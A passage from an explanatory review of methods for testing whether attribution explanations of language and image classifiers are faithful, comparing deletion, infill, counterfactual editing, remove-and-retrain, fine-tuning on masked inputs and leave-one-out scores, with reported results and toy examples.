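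The 44-point drop is an extreme case. Across the seven models and three short-text datasets, deletion gave the higher win rate in 14 of 21 comparisons. The median gap was 1.7 points and the mean was 4.6, or about 2.7 without Llama-3.2 on e-SNLI. For comparison, the 95% confidence interval for that model's 86.4% extends about 4 points either way, and GPT-2's win rate on short film reviews ranged from 43% to 73% depending on how its prompt was worded. The choice of operation therefore usually matters little on short text, but nobody can tell in advance which cases will be exceptions.

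A large gap doesn't show which grade is wrong. Infill avoids broken grammar but can change the question. In Basu and Chakraborty's illustration, it surrounds "gorgeous" and "seductive" with "slow" and "familiar", and the win rate falls from 92% to 44%. The two words may still be the reason for the original answer, but they now have to outweigh criticism that wasn't in the original review. In e-SNLI, the answer depends on how two sentences relate, so borrowed words could easily create a new relation between them. This could explain the drop for Llama-3.2, though the paper doesn't test it.

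Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both grades, treating agreement as strong evidence and disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. They also suggest treating the two grades as bounds, but the right value may not lie between them. In the parity task, grades from several kinds of removal could agree perfectly and still favor the wrong tokens.

Comparing explanations with random selections has limits too. When they put unknown-word tokens in the gaps for GPT-2, the win rate for attention fell from 59.8% to 12.9%. They attribute this to degenerate outputs. Their scoring may also contribute, because it counts a tie with a random selection as a loss. If a model gives nearly the same output whatever tokens remain, an explanation can get a very low win rate without being worse than random.

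### Letting an editor rewrite the text

*Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, 2024) proposes a test of explanations for autoregressive language models, which predict each token from the ones before it. The test masks the 10% of tokens that the explanation ranks highest, and a second model, the editor, fills the gaps with the aim of changing the classifier's answer. If the answer stays the same, another 10% are masked, up to a limit of 50%. An explanation scores better if the answer changes with less masking.

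They also measured how often altered text was out-of-distribution, meaning that the classifier's underlying language model assigned it a lower probability than it assigned 99% of the original sentences. The table covers short film reviews. The ranges span the three explanation methods that selected the tokens and, in the first row, three editors.

| What replaced the tokens | Fine-tuned Gemma-2b | Instruction-tuned Gemma-2b |
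|---|---|---|
| The editor's text | 0.4–2.0% | 1.3–10.9% |
| Nothing (deletion) | 0.3–2.3% | 19.9–81.4% |
| Mask token | 0.0–0.5% | 93.3–98.5% |
| Unknown-word token | 0.6–1.8% | 97.3–99.8% |

For the instruction-tuned model, deletion also makes comparisons between methods unfair. Deleting the tokens selected by gradients produced unfamiliar text 19.9% of the time, compared with 81.4% for those selected by KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values. A difference in the methods' grades could simply reflect how often deletion produced unfamiliar text.

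The low figures for the fine-tuned model are harder to interpret. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh take them as a sign that fine-tuning makes a model resilient to altered text. But they also cite evidence that fine-tuning erodes the general knowledge of language that a model needs to recognize strange text. The altered reviews may therefore be just as strange to the fine-tuned model, but its likelihoods may no longer reflect that.

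Occlusion did fairly well on this test, which is less circular than deletion because the editor supplies new words. On short reviews, changing the fine-tuned model's label took 33% to 37% masking when tokens were chosen by occlusion score and 44% to 46% when they were chosen at random. For the instruction-tuned model, the figures were about 41% and 44% to 45%. Sentences whose label never changed were counted as 50%, which makes all the methods look more alike. On news topics, no method consistently beat random selection for the instruction-tuned model.

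This test requires training an editor and generating new text at every step, which takes a lot of compute for long inputs. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh warn that the editor may learn to exploit the classifier's shortcuts, and they tested only classification. The editor also changes the question on purpose, so a good grade shows that new words in the selected positions can change the answer. Changing the 0 in `1011` to a 1 would change the answer as reliably as changing a 1 to a 0.

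### Retraining after removal

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced another correction, ROAR ("remove and retrain"). ROAR removes the same share of top-ranked features from every example, trains a new model on what remains and measures its accuracy. A large fall in accuracy suggests that the explanations found informative features. The new model trains on inputs with the same kind of damage, so unfamiliarity cannot explain the fall.

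Retraining takes the most computation, with five training runs for each explanation method at each level of removal. Cai and colleagues point out that ROAR also requires explanations for the whole training set, while an ordinary deletion test requires them only for test examples. Redundancy remains a problem, because accuracy might not fall until all copies of the same information are gone.

The new model may also learn to answer the changed question. Suppose ROAR removes one 1 from every parity string that has one. A string that originally had an odd number of 1s now has an even number, and vice versa. The new model can simply learn the reverse rule, so its accuracy would barely fall and the 1s would look unimportant. (This example is not from the ROAR paper.)

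Cai and colleagues describe a related failure, in which removing the highest-scoring features first leaves those with negative scores, which can still help to identify the class. For example, if only criticism is left in positive reviews and only praise in negative ones, a new model can learn that praise means "negative". In their tests on three image datasets with 90% of the features removed, every explanation method did worse under ROAR than random removal.

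They propose keeping the top-ranked features instead and adjusting only the classifier's last layer. With 10% of the training data and epochs, this was about 100 times as fast as full retraining. They favor this method partly because it ranks integrated gradients first in the small-scale tests, as theory leads them to expect. That is weak support, because a test is meant to check such expectations. When integrated gradients did no better than random on a larger image transformer, they looked for the fault in integrated gradients.

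Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found another way to improve a ROAR grade without improving the explanation. They processed heatmaps without using the model or the data, so the processing could not add information about the model. The grades often improved anyway, which they attribute to ROAR giving blurry heatmaps better grades. More fundamentally, ROAR grades explanations of one model by training others. *GANMEX* (2020) describes the result as more of an indication of which features matter in the dataset.

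### Fine-tuning on incomplete inputs

*F-Fidelity* (2024) stays closer to the original model by fine-tuning it on altered inputs and running the deletion test on the adapted version. This takes less computation than training a new model for each explanation method, but Basu and Chakraborty note that it requires fine-tuning for each dataset and access to the model's weights, which rules out models available only through an API. *F-Fidelity* leaves fine-tuning with limited data to future work. The adapted model may also behave differently from the original.

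*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) avoids this mismatch by including masked text in the original fine-tuning, so that people use and test the same model. This didn't reduce RoBERTa's performance on any of 16 datasets. The approach resembles that of Hase and colleagues. Its drawback is that developers must apply it before deployment.

Training a classifier on masked inputs still can't restore the missing context. If 0s and 1s are equally likely, a perfectly trained parity classifier would output 0.5 whenever any symbol is masked. Every selection of two symbols from `1011` would then get 0.5 on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The wrong selection would no longer score better than the right one, but the test still couldn't tell them apart.

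### Leave-one-out as the standard

Some papers use occlusion scores, usually under the name "leave-one-out", as the target for other methods. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) does this for language models that answer questions from documents. The score of a sentence or paragraph is how much the log-probability of the model's original response falls when that part is removed. Scoring a long document this way can take far more compute than generating the response.

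Liu and colleagues speed up the calculation of leave-one-out scores by reusing calculations for the unchanged text, narrowing the search from paragraphs to sentences, and running a smaller model from the same family. Together, these methods can make it over 300 times as fast. They grade each approximation by how well it finds the parts of the text with unusually high leave-one-out scores. Those scores are the right target here by definition, because the goal is to estimate the effect of a removal, so any disagreement with them is an error in the approximation.

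Their results also suggest that removing sentences causes fewer problems than removing words. Scores from an 8-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from a 70-billion-parameter model. If the scores mostly reflected each model's quirks in handling damaged text, they would probably agree less, although models from one family may share some quirks.

They also found a correlation of 0.97 between the effect of removing a whole paragraph and the sum of the effects of removing its sentences. This suggests that interactions between sentences within a paragraph seldom dominate. But the comparison doesn't test interactions between paragraphs, and the questions come from HotpotQA, where answers combine facts from several paragraphs.

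In *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) go further and treat leave-one-out scores as ground truth for each token's contribution. They use these scores to judge two versions of relevance propagation. When attention weights multiply a signal, AttnLRP splits the relevance equally between the weights and the signal, while CP-LRP gives it all to the signal. The table shows each method's correlation with leave-one-out in BERT, and the gap between two deletion curves, one removing the least relevant tokens first and the other removing the most relevant first. A larger gap is better.

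| Method | SST: correlation | SST: gap | IMDB: correlation | IMDB: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |

Relevance propagation is a poor explanation by the correlations, especially for the long IMDB reviews. But both versions do better than leave-one-out on the deletion curves, and on IMDB their gaps are twice as large. Redundancy could explain this, although You and colleagues don't discuss it. A long review may repeat its praise, and deletion will lower the output faster with a method that gives all of that praise credit than with one that scores each word near zero.

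### Which side a disagreement counts against

You et al. also give an example in which the fault clearly lies with relevance propagation. A model multiplies three inputs, 2, 3 and 4, to get 24. AttnLRP's rule gives scores of 6, 6 and 12 if the model multiplies the first two numbers first, and 12, 6 and 6 if it starts with the last two. The order makes no difference to the output, so the scores shouldn't depend on it, whether or not leave-one-out is the standard.

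Leave-one-out gives each input a score of 24 in both cases, because setting any of them to zero makes the product zero. The scores are consistent, but they add up to 72, so they can't be each input's contribution to an output of 24. You et al. acknowledge that their masking may also create unfamiliar inputs.

Results are also mixed on the tasks with known answers. The best version of relevance propagation beat occlusion at subtraction, but it missed the moneybag in the coin game.

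When the two methods disagree on ordinary text, the check to run depends on which one gives the higher score. If relevance propagation gives high scores to several words that each have a leave-one-out score near zero, deleting them together can show whether they are redundant. A large fall in the output would mean that the near-zero scores were misleading. If leave-one-out gives a high score to a word that has little relevance under propagation, removing the word in a different way can show whether the score came from the blank left in its place. If the score stays high, the output does depend on the word, perhaps because the word changes how the network processes its neighbours.
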